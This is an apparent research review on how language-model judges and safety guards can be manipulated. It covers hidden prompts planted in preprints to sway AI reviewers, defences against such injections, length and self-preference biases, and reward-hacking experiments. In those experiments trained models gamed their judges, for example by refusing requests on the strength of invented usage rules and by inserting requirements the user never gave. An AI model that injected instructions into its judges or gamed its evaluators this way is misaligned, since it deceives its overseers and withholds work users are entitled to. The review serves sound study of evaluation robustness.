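Researchers have already tried to instruct AI judges outside experiments. *'Positive review only'* (Nikkei Asia, July 2025) reported hidden prompts in preprints, which are drafts posted online before peer review, from 14 academic institutions in eight countries. White text or tiny type hid the prompts from human readers, but a language model processing the file could still read them.

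Lin searched the preprint server arXiv for telltale phrases and found 18 such papers, one more than the first reports had identified. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three specified which strengths and weaknesses the review should mention. Lin found none on four other preprint servers. The true number is probably higher, because authors could remove the text before posting a paper.

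It is unclear whether the prompts worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of one of them. The model disregarded part of the instruction and would have given the paper a very high rating anyway. In Lin's test, hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism. Some people defended the prompts as traps for reviewers who broke a ban on AI. Lin doubts this, because a trap would work just as well with an instruction that did not benefit the author.

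The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found hidden prompts in a handful of the papers they had accepted for 2025. ICML's *Publication Ethics* calls the practice scientific misconduct, even though reviewers were forbidden to use language models, and compares it to offering a bribe to someone who isn't supposed to take one. The organisers reported the authors to the conference's oversight bodies but didn't reject the papers, because the conference was only about a week away. For 2026, ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, classed an author's hidden prompt as attempted collusion and held reviewers responsible for reviews that a model wrote for them.

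In 2026 ICML's organisers used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. Each submitted paper contained an invisible instruction to include two phrases in the review, chosen at random from a list of 170,000 (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The organisers searched these reviewers' reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match. They found 795 violating reviews by 506 people and rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of them.

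NeurIPS adopted a similar method that year and also bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden prompt. He also objected that the trap treats reviewers as suspects.

Before the ICML deadline, Agarwal and colleagues found that most frontier models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Subramanian's figures were only 0.4% to 2.3%, but those judges had a warning about grading claims, and obeying the note would have meant choosing the worse answer. A reviewer's chatbot may have no such warning, and including two odd phrases in a review hardly conflicts with the request to write one. A model can therefore resist an order to change its verdict and still follow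 instructions that seem harmless.

### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence would be to give the rule and the message separate channels, so that the model could never mistake one for the other. Prompts can only imitate this separation. Li and colleagues tried putting markers around the answer, repeating the task after it, and warning the judge about manipulation. These measures add only a few words to each call, but they did not reduce the success rate of attacks on OpenChat's translation task, which was 60% with no defence and 61–63% with these measures.

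A company could enforce a stricter separation by having one model extract facts from the message and another apply the rule to those facts. The second model would never see the agent's wording, which is safer but hides the tone and emphasis that can make a message promotional. The first model could still be fooled. Subramanian's checklists, which replace one broad comparison with narrow questions about each answer, are a milder version of the same idea. They made the false note succeed less often against all but one of the vulnerable decision models, and made some weaker models more accurate. But they raised DReX-Max's failure rate on a different attack from 5% to 22%.

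Developers can also train a judge on examples that contain embedded instructions and reward it for ignoring them. Large models' resistance to Subramanian's note might come partly from such training, but also from greater ability or the warning in the prompt. Haiku's behaviour suggests that a judge may learn to associate such notes with bad answers and mark down honest answers that contain them. The training examples would therefore need to include honest messages with similar notes.

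Detectors are meant to catch manipulated text before the judge sees it. Li and colleagues tested two that flag text to which a language model assigns low probability, and their accuracy was 48% and 51%, about the same as guessing. A third used a language model to check whether the text was an attempt to change the task. It caught 65% of the attacks but, judging from the reported figures, also flagged 10 of 30 clean answers. At that rate, the sales company would lose a third of its honest messages and pay for an extra model call each time. The detector would also be exposed to the same hostile text as the judge.

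Another defence, retokenisation, disrupts the exact wording by splitting some words into unusual fragments before the judge reads them. It cut the attacks' average success rate against OpenChat to 17%, the lowest among the defences that alter the input, but two of the 15 attacks still succeeded at least 90% of the time. Li and colleagues warn that retokenisation can also make a judge less accurate on ordinary text.

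Paraphrasing goes further by having another model rewrite the message. This should break up strings of odd characters, but a good paraphrase preserves meaning, so it may also preserve an instruction to the judge. It may also remove evidence the judge needs. If "Please review your plan by Friday" becomes "You may want to review your plan", the false deadline is gone before the message reaches the judge.

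A company could instead ask several different models and combine their verdicts. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one kind of attack succeeded 39% of the time against a committee of three models, 27% against five and 19% against seven. A committee of seven requires seven calls for every message. The models also don't fail independently. Among the open models tested, more than half of the attacks that fooled one also fooled another. The experiments used older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the rates may differ for current ones.

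### Would a purposive judge discount the instruction?

The sales company's rule is meant to protect customers from pressure. A line telling the judge to approve a message is irrelevant to whether customers will feel pressured by that message. A judge that decided only by the rule's purpose would therefore give the line no weight.

This argument assumes that the judge treats the line as something to assess. A successful injection may instead change the task the model performs, so that it stops applying the rule. Putting the statement of purpose in the prompt isn't enough to prevent this, because the injected line is part of the same text.

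The argument is also weaker against false information than against bare commands. Real approval from the compliance department would be some evidence that the message doesn't pressure customers, so a purposive judge can't dismiss the forged clearance as irrelevant. It has to work out who wrote the clearance, which it can't do from the rule's purpose. In another of Subramanian's tests, fake citations changed about 30% of each general language model's verdicts, including those of Opus 5.5 with reasoning. Some of those changes may have been justified, because one set of altered answers failed a check that their substance was unchanged.

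An agent could misstate the rule's purpose, perhaps by claiming that the company introduced it only to stop false discounts. If believable, the claim could decide the verdict of a judge that considers the rule's purpose, but it would matter less to one that considers only the wording. In an experiment described later, a trained model similarly used invented rules to persuade its judge.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Subramanian compared judges that knew a rule's purpose with judges that didn't. Their results on reasoning are the closest evidence, but they are inconclusive. Reasoning lowered GPT-5.6's failure rate from 2.3% to 1.1%, a difference of about three verdicts, while DeepSeek-R1 did no better than GPT-4o. The tests also didn't require judges to reason about a rule's purpose.

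A direct test would give the same model three sets of instructions: the rule alone, the rule with its purpose, and the rule with an order to ignore anything addressed to the judge. It would add notes to the judge to both honest and promotional messages, since a judge that has only learned to penalize notes would block the honest messages that contain them. Some notes should misstate the rule's purpose, because they may fool a judge that considers purpose more easily than one that reads only the rule's words.

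## Do judges favour long answers and their own writing?

Some language-model judges favour long answers, but so do classifiers trained on labels, so length bias alone is no reason to prefer either guard. It is less clear that judges favour their own writing, because a judge that gives its own answers high marks may have written good ones. An agent can exploit either bias by changing how much it writes or how its writing sounds. Telling the judge to ignore notes about grading does not prevent this, because the agent doesn't have to address the judge.

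### Length and substance

Length bias is a preference for extra text that adds nothing useful. A long answer may still deserve to beat a short one if it covers more. If the sales agent surrounds its storage message with three paragraphs of accurate usage figures, the message still puts the same pressure on the customer, so a judge that blocks the short version should block the long one too.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made an early attempt to measure judges' bias towards long answers. They took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded items in front of the originals, so a list of five items became a list of ten that made each point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in two.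 The judges always called a tie when shown two identical answers, so their preference for padded answers wasn't random guessing.

Researchers can measure length bias on ordinary answers, which saves the work of writing padded ones. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) takes a judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a length bias of 0.30. *AudioJudge* (2025) instead used pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as equal, and found that every judge tested preferred the longer answer.

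In that experiment the bias hardly affected how the judges ranked different models, because equal pairs made up only about 20% of the data. The bias matters more in training, because an agent produces many variants of the same message, which often differ in little except length. Suppose a padded variant and a plain one start equally likely, and the judge scores the padded one 0.2 higher. By the formula in the first section, training with β = 0.25 raises the padded variant's share from 50% to 69%. With a weaker penalty for straying from the original model (β = 0.05), the share rises to 98%.

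### Length-controlled scoring

AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a judge based on GPT-4 compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The chatbot's score is its win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The judge favours longer answers, but the test's designers didn't correct for this at first because people had shown a similar preference on the same data. After the test became a public leaderboard, it turned out that developers could exploit the judge's preference far more than they could have exploited people's.

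Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily a model can win more comparisons by giving longer answers. They changed only the instructions given to the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, and compared its new answers with its standard ones. The new answers won 22.9% of comparisons when the model was told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

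Their remedy is to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They model the judge's preference as

P(chatbot wins) = logistic(A + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + B)

where logistic(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A is the difference in strength between the chatbot and the baseline, and B adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. Δ is the length of the chatbot's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length adds less. The researchers fit the formula to the judge's recorded verdicts, set the length term to zero, and average the resulting probabilities.

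Suppose a chatbot is somewhat weaker than the baseline (A = −0.4), its answers are one standard deviation longer, φ is 0.8, and B is zero. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61, so the chatbot wins 55% of the time. Without the length term it would win 40%, so it looks slightly better than the baseline only because its answers are longer. If they were two standard deviations longer, it would still win only 59% of the time.

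With the correction, the GPT-4 baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% as its instructions changed. The scores' rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The models that lost the most places were open ones trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Dubois and colleagues think the developers of these models may have been exploiting the length bias.

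The regression removes the effect of length whether or not the longer answers deserved to win, so a length-controlled score probably removes some credit that longer answers deserved. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis which argued that long answers win mainly because they contain more information.

Developers can also game the correction. A developer could truncate a chatbot's weak answers, so that the regression attributes their low scores to length and restores the lost marks. Dubois and colleagues limit this by adding a mild penalty on large values of φ.

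A guard has to judge each message individually, whereas a leaderboard only needs to be fair on average. A company could still subtract an estimated length effect from each message's score before using it as a reward. Padding would then raise the reward less, but the agent could switch to something the correction doesn't cover, such as headings or bullet points.

### Newer judges and conflicting measurements

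In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on two sets of answer pairs to separate the effect of length from that of substance. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other with no new facts. In another 25, one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that judges on substance should have no preference in the first set but prefer the complete answer in the second.

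All five judges passed the second test, preferring the complete answer in 88–100% of cases, but they differed on padding. For each judge under three prompts, the table gives the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Told to reason step by step | Reasoning, scoring criteria and both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
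| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

More elaborate prompts moved the verdicts towards the longer answer in eight cases out of ten. This may be partly because the written criteria included completeness and depth of reasoning, and padding can be mistaken for either. The sample is small, and the measure is less reliable because some of the "expanded" answers were shorter than the originals. But for GPT-4o the change of 0.30 is a net shift of 15 pairs out of 50, which is too large to dismiss as noise.

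Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) reached a very different conclusion in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,391 pairs of answers from the benchmark MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, and between 0.0009 and 0.0035 for Soumik's five models, all of which were in the study. Norman and colleagues infer that length has become much less of a practical concern, although they warn that they used only one prompt for comparing answers.

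The two studies measure different things, so +0.44 for Llama in one doesn't contradict 0.0011 in the other. MT-Bench pairs mostly differ in quality, and a judge may decide on quality and use length only when it finds no other difference. Soumik's padded pairs remove the other differences. They are the more relevant test for a guard, because an agent in training can create such cases at will.

The near-zero correlations are also a little puzzling. The judges agreed with people on 79–85% of the pairs where people had a preference, and people tend to like longer answers, so even an unbiased judge might have shown some correlation with length.

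Norman and colleagues switched off their judges' built-in reasoning. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested what reasoning adds using Qwen 3 4B, a small model that can answer with or without writing out its reasoning. On tasks with verifiable answers, they had another model lengthen the worse answer in each pair. The judge scored 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it. Padding was among the hardest of the six manipulations for the judge, and clearly the hardest when it used reasoning.

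Reasoning helped Qwen, but most of Soumik's judges favoured padding at least as much when told to reason. This is probably because one answer in each of Jayarao and colleagues' pairs was worse, often verifiably so, and a judge that works through the problem can find the mistake and ignore the padding. Soumik's pairs contained no mistake to find, so the judges may have based their choice on the extra detail. The storage message is more like the second case, since every statement in it could be true.

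How a judge was trained also seems to matter. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of the four judges showed length bias, but the fourth, a Skywork model, did not.

Formatting was a bigger problem than length for most of Soumik's judges. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges strongly preferred the one with headings and bullet points to the one in plain prose, scoring from +0.40 to +0.76 on the same scale as the table, while GPT-4o scored only +0.10. Two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while the four judges with strong preferences chose it 73–97% of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did help here, lowering Claude's score from +0.68 to +0.49 and Gemini Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60.

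### Length in label-trained guards

Raters find complex answers hard to assess and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. If they do, a reward model trained on their choices learns to give longer answers higher scores.

Training a chatbot against such a model teaches it to pad its answers. Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that answers grew steadily longer during training, with repeated statements, complicated formatting and empty phrases, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). Much of the apparent improvement from the standard training method came from length. Methods that train directly on labelled comparisons have the same problem.

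Reward models that score each step of a solution can also favour longer steps. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which such models gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was unchanged. But lengthening a solution barely changed the scores of the two 7-billion-parameter models that Tiwari and colleagues tested. Some reasoning models have also learned to produce "stalling tokens", the survey's term for repetitive thoughts and pointless self-corrections that look like careful work.

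Both guards can therefore reward padding, but none of these studies tested a purposive judge and a classifier on the same padded messages. To correct the classifier, the sales company can add long and short examples to both of its piles of labelled messages, so that length no longer predicts the label. It can't easily retrain a judge it rents from another company, but it can choose a different one or adjust the judge's scores.

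### Would a stated purpose make padding useless?

Stating a purpose should in principle reduce length bias, since three paragraphs of usage figures have no bearing on whether a message pressures customers. But nobody seems to have tested this. The closest test is of Soumik's scoring criteria, which were introduced alongside other changes and mostly made matters worse. Stating a purpose could also backfire. A judge told that messages should help customers understand their accounts may count the extra figures in a message's favour and overlook the sales pitch among them.

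Most of the evidence on length comes from judges that choose the better of two answers, whereas a guard looks for violations. Extra text might distract the guard, as added refusals distracted WildGuard in Eiras and colleagues' test, but it also gives the guard more places to find a violation. An agent trained against such a guard might learn to write less.

### Favouritism or quality?

Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own answers when they are in fact better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers said their data couldn't establish whether the models had a self-preference, partly because they had no easy way to rewrite an answer in another model's style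 without changing its quality.

A judge may score its own answers above its rivals' because they are better. If expert graders would give a model's answers an average of 8 out of 10 and its rivals' answers 7, a fair judge built on that model would give the same scores, yet the gap alone would look like favouritism. To separate bias from quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted "gold" score from the score the judge gives its own answer. If the judge gives itself 8.5 and the gold score is 8, the bias is 0.5. Any error in the gold score carries over into this estimate.

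*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for wrong answers by another model of similar ability. It does this because a judge that got a hard question wrong may find the same kind of wrong answer convincing, whoever wrote it. If the figures were 40% and 37%, only the three-point difference would count as self-preference, and the rest would be ordinary error.

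Corrections like these can make the effect disappear. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges scored selections made by themselves and by other models. Kimi K2.6 appeared to favour itself the most, but nearly all the other judges also ranked its selections among the best. After accounting for quality and for two judges that were poor at telling good work from bad, the researchers found no significant self-preference, and on originality the judges were slightly harder on themselves.

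That is an average, however, and the effect varied substantially from judge to judge. A company that uses one judge may have a biased one even if judges in general aren't biased. A more capable judge won't necessarily be fairer, because the bias has no strong correlation with a judge's ability, according to Soumik's summary of *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026).

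For a guard, ordinary error can matter as much as favouritism. If the sales agent and its judge run on the same model, and that model treats a false deadline as acceptable, the judge will let the message through even if it has no preference for familiar writing.

### Recognition and familiarity

One explanation for why judges favour their own writing, even when they aren't told who wrote it, is that they recognise it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* credits Panickssery, Bowman and Feng with showing in 2024 that language models can recognise their own text and also prefer it.

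The other explanation needs no recognition. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it, and perplexity measures how surprising the whole text is to the model. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n)

Perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of one half, and 10 if every token has a probability of one tenth. A model tends to write text to which it assigns high probability, so its own answers have low perplexity to that model. A judge that favours low-perplexity text will therefore favour its own answers, even if it doesn't recognise them as its own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) attributes this explanation to Wataoka and colleagues (2024).

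The explanations have different consequences for gaming. If judges favour text that they recognise as their own, an agent built on an unrelated model gains nothing unless the judge mistakes the agent's text for its own. If they favour familiar text, any agent gains by writing what the judge finds predictable, and reinforcement learning could find that style by trial and error. *Beyond the Surface* identifies the style of the text and the judge's later training data as factors that influence self-preference.

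### When the agent and its guard are related

A company may well judge its sales agent with the same model the agent runs on, or a cheaper version of it. *Who Judges Matters* lists several studies that found judges prefer models from their own family, including one that adjusted for the quality of the answers. Another study found that judges favour models that behave similarly to themselves, so buying the judge from a different provider may not be enough to avoid the bias.

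Related training data can create the same problem between models from different makers. Suppose the company trains its agent on 50,000 customer messages written by GPT-5.6, and then uses GPT-5.6 as the judge. The agent may be an open model from another provider, but it has learned to write like its judge. Researchers call this "preference leakage". A check for self-preference based only on the models' names would miss it.

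A label-trained classifier doesn't write anything, so it can't favour its own writing, but it can learn a preference from whoever labelled its examples. Developers often have a language model write the labels because people are slow and expensive. As Wang and colleagues point out, the reward then carries that model's blind spots and biases about language. If the labelling model wrongly passes 10% of disguised sales messages in its own style and 4% of those in other styles, a classifier that fits the labels well will reproduce roughly the same difference, even on messages the labelling model never labelled.

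Labels written by people can cause a similar problem. If one model wrote most of the honest messages in the company's archive and a human sales team wrote most of the promotional ones, the classifier can learn to treat the model's style as a sign of honesty. An agent from the same model family would then start with an unintended advantage. But the company can inspect a classifier's labels, find out who wrote each message and balance authorship across the two groups.

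None of these studies trained an agent against a judge that favours its own writing, so we can only infer what such training would produce. It can move the agent's style towards text that is familiar to the judge. If the agent and the judge come from the same model family, the usual penalty for diverging from the original model keeps their styles close and so preserves any advantage the agent already has.

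Nobody appears to have tested whether stating a rule's purpose reduces self-preference either. The nearest evidence is discouraging. According to *Who Judges Matters*, Pombal and colleagues found in 2026 that judges preferred writing from their own model family even when scoring against a written list of criteria. A purpose gives a judge a better reason for its verdict, but the judge may apply the right purpose and still let a message through if familiar writing seems less like pressure.

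## Does reasoning protect a judge that a model is trained to please?

In the most thorough experiment on this question so far, reasoning did not protect the judges. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained language models against judges that reasoned and judges that didn't, and the models learned to game both kinds. The tricks that worked on reasoning judges often worked on a stronger judge too, whereas the stronger judge gave low scores to models that had gamed the non-reasoning judges.

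### How the judges learned

The stronger judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It read chatbots' answers to users' instructions and scored each one from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues chose it partly because they could read its reasoning. They called it the "gold-standard" judge and treated its scores as the truth, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model.

They used about 164,000 of the gold-standard judge's scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. The direct scorers, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score immediately. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters because they took more compute to run, were trained in two stages. They first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and scores, and then reinforcement learning rewarded them for accurate scores. If s is the gold-standard score and ŝ is the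 judge's, the reward was 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81, so a judge that missed by three points still earned 0.89. This second stage mainly stopped the judges from producing malformed output, which they had done 5–10% of the time.

A direct scorer is a label-trained classifier with ten possible labels instead of two, since it learns only from the gold-standard judge's scores. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) likewise describes reward models as text classifiers. The scorers' prompt listed some general rules, such as following the user's instruction precisely, but didn't explain their purposes. One rule was to look for content designed to win a high score and to treat any answer containing it as very poor. Liu and colleagues added this rule because models in their early runs produced such content.

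### Similar on a test, different in training

The researchers first measured how closely each judge's scores agreed with the gold-standard judge's on 738 examples, using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter direct scorer from 42 to 88. The reasoning judges reached 86 with 4 billion parameters and 89 with 8 billion, so a developer who relied on this test would have had little reason to add reasoning.

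Liu and colleagues then trained three small chat models, one Llama and two Qwen, with the judge's score as the reward. Most of the models trained against direct scorers eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. With larger direct scorers, the gold-standard scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. With the largest scorer, the researchers also tried four strengths of the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, but the reward hacking continued.

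Models trained against the two larger reasoning judges also got nearly full marks from those judges, but this time the gold-standard judge's scores kept rising too. They rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. For models trained against the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, the gold-standard judge's scores fell as training went on, though less than for models trained against a direct scorer of the same size.

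The training method may help explain the sudden rise. For each instruction, the model wrote eight answers. The algorithm subtracted the group's average score from each answer's score and divided the result by the standard deviation. If seven answers score 5 and one scores 9, the best answer gets a weight of about +2.5 and the others about −0.35. A rare high-scoring answer can therefore strongly affect training as soon as the model produces it. Liu and colleagues inferred from the jump that the models had found an effective strategy, and read the answers to identify it.

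### The invented rule

A Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge used the same strategy in more than 100 answers. It refused the user's request, claiming that a usage rule forbade it. It then made up a rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for and praised its refusal as correct. It also inserted text that made the answer seem to end before the praise began.

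In one case, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed. The model claimed that it wasn't allowed to write text of any kind. In its reasoning, the gold-standard judge accepted the ban as genuine, found nothing adversarial in the answer and gave it a score of 9. The researchers rewrote the judge's prompt several times and added rules against this strategy, but the judge still failed to detect the trick.

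The strategy also misled GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. GPT-4.1 is a standard judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. On the benchmark's 250 creative-writing prompts, the Llama model scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which put it ahead of Gemini 2.5 and close to OpenAI's o3. On 500 difficult prompts in subjects such as programming and mathematics, it scored only 39.1%, against a different baseline. The two models that started from Qwen didn't match its benchmark results, so the strategy's success depended partly on the starting model. Both judges it fooled date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

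Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama model against a reasoning judge that compared two answers instead of scoring one. This model scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult prompts. Its answers added requirements that the user had never stated, and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own, which counted against the competing answer. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports something similar in mathematics, where the trained model added an extra problem and the judge graded that instead, giving full marks to an answer that failed the real task.

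### What the reasoning contributed

A high score from the gold-standard judge therefore did not prove quality. It would be good evidence only if the trained models had not found mistakes that the gold-standard judge itself makes. A second judge could detect the direct scorers' failure, but the reasoning judges' failure looked like success. That makes the reasoning judges' failure more dangerous for a company that checks its agent with a second, stronger judge.

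Liu and colleagues varied the judges' training to find out why the reasoning judges produced such high scores. The table compares these judges and lists their sizes in billions of parameters.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold-standard judge | Gold-standard scores of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scorer, 14B | 87.8 | Low by the end |
| Direct scorer with rubrics, 14B | 89.7 | Low by the end |
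| Reasoning judge that never saw the gold-standard reasoning, 8B | 86.0 | Low by the end |
| Reasoning judge, low effort, 8B | 79.9 | Low by the end |
| Reasoning judge, medium effort, 8B | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort on average |
| Reasoning judge, high effort, 8B | 89.3 | High |

The gold-standard judge wrote a rubric, or list of criteria for judging an answer, for each instruction. The rubrics gave the direct scorer the highest agreement in the table, but models still learned to hack the scorer.

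Some reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning on the gold-standard judge's scores alone, without seeing its reasoning. They wrote out their own reasoning, but models hacked them much as they hacked the direct scorers. Longer reasoning helped the judges that did imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning. Their reasoning averaged 43 tokens at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high.

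These results suggest that the successful judges worked because they were close copies of the gold-standard judge. A perfect copy would pass this experiment automatically, since any answer that fooled the copy would also fool the original. Judges that learned their own way of reasoning probably had weaknesses that the gold-standard judge didn't share and could therefore detect. If so, the copies learned the gold-standard judge's errors along with its skill. Some of the slow improvement before the sudden rise may have been real, but the researchers had no independent measure of quality to confirm it.

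### Would a purposive judge have questioned the rule?

The trained model deceived its judge with a false norm, which changed the rule the judge used to decide whether refusing to write the essay was right. The model did not hide its refusal.

A judge that reads rules by their purpose has some reason to be suspicious of a rule that forbids a chatbot to write text, because Fuller's question, "What can this rule be for?", has no obvious answer. The gold-standard judge's prompt also told it to consider first whether the answer carried out the user's instruction, which the supposed ban made impossible. The judge could have noticed this conflict, but it reasoned consistently from a false premise. Reasoning for longer from the same premise would have led to the same verdict.

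But a trained model could also invent a rule with a believable purpose, such as a school's ban on writing pupils' essays. As with the forged clearance from the compliance department, thinking about purpose wouldn't tell the judge whether the rule was genuine. The more reliable warning sign is that the rule appears only in the material being judged. A judge can act on that sign without considering the rule's purpose.

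### A contrary result in creative writing

Discriminative reward models output a score through an added layer, while generative ones write their verdict as text. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared two types of generative model as judges of short stories. "Thinking" judges reasoned before choosing the better of two stories. "Answer-Only" judges wrote just the letter A or B, so they worked much like discriminative classifiers.

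The gold judge was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers had trained it on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, with readers' votes as the labels, and it matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. It then labelled nearly 22,000 more pairs for the smaller judges, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The Thinking judges were more accurate than the Answer-Only judges at every size.

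The researchers then had other models write two stories for each prompt and trained them to produce more of what the judge preferred. They rated the trained models by Elo, the chess rating system, with the gold judge deciding each match. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the model trained against the Answer-Only judge reached a higher peak rating. The average advantage at the peak was 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two matches in three. By the end of training, models trained against Thinking judges had fallen an average of 130 points from their peak, compared with 60 for those trained against Answer-Only judges.

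This result may not contradict Liu and colleagues' findings, because the Thinking judges had learned from labels alone. They resemble Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges that never saw the gold-standard reasoning, and models hacked those too. In both experiments, the more successful judges worked the same way as the gold judge, which reasoned in Liu and colleagues' experiment and answered directly in Raychev and colleagues'. Raychev and colleagues suggest that shared preferences could account for part of the Answer-Only advantage.

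There are other reasons for caution. A different judge preferred the stories from Answer-Only training in only 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of those stories began with the same line. The two types of judge also differed in how they were trained, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Discriminative models also have weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight that output a single score. These models preferred a good answer to a hacked one in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, and the largest did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of attack.

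### Why test accuracy predicts so little

Raychev and colleagues found that a Thinking judge partway through its training, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%. The later version's extra accuracy on old examples didn't help with the new stories the writer learned to produce.

Accuracy does matter when the differences between judges are large. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics against judges that answered yes or no without reasoning. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, judges better at telling right solutions from wrong ones were fooled less severely (a rank correlation of −0.69). But even the best judge came to accept more answers without a matching gain in correct ones. No pairing raised the model's accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points, and accuracy fell with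 weak judges. Many of the accepted answers were fluent solutions with a mistake, such as a wrong final sum.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) fine-tuned a model to occasionally produce each of 14 kinds of worthless answer. To predict which kind the model would exploit first, they multiplied how often it already produced each kind by how often the judge accepted it. In their main experiment, models exploited the judge in 12 runs. The product predicted the first kind exploited correctly in all 12, while the judge's acceptance rate alone did so in six.

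The invented rule may also have been easy for the Llama model to find, because chat models already cite usage rules when they refuse requests.

### Gaming a list of criteria

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. They trained one version against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another against a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. They then checked the judges' verdicts with three stronger models that were not used in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

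The researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that all three checkers rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They passed answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

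In these cases, the model exploited the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a model exploiting the rule, which a stronger judge didn't prevent. After training against the strong medical judge, the new model's answers beat the original model's on 85.8% of questions when the three checkers applied the rubrics. When the same checkers compared the answers without rubrics, they preferred the original model's on 78.4% of questions. The new answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

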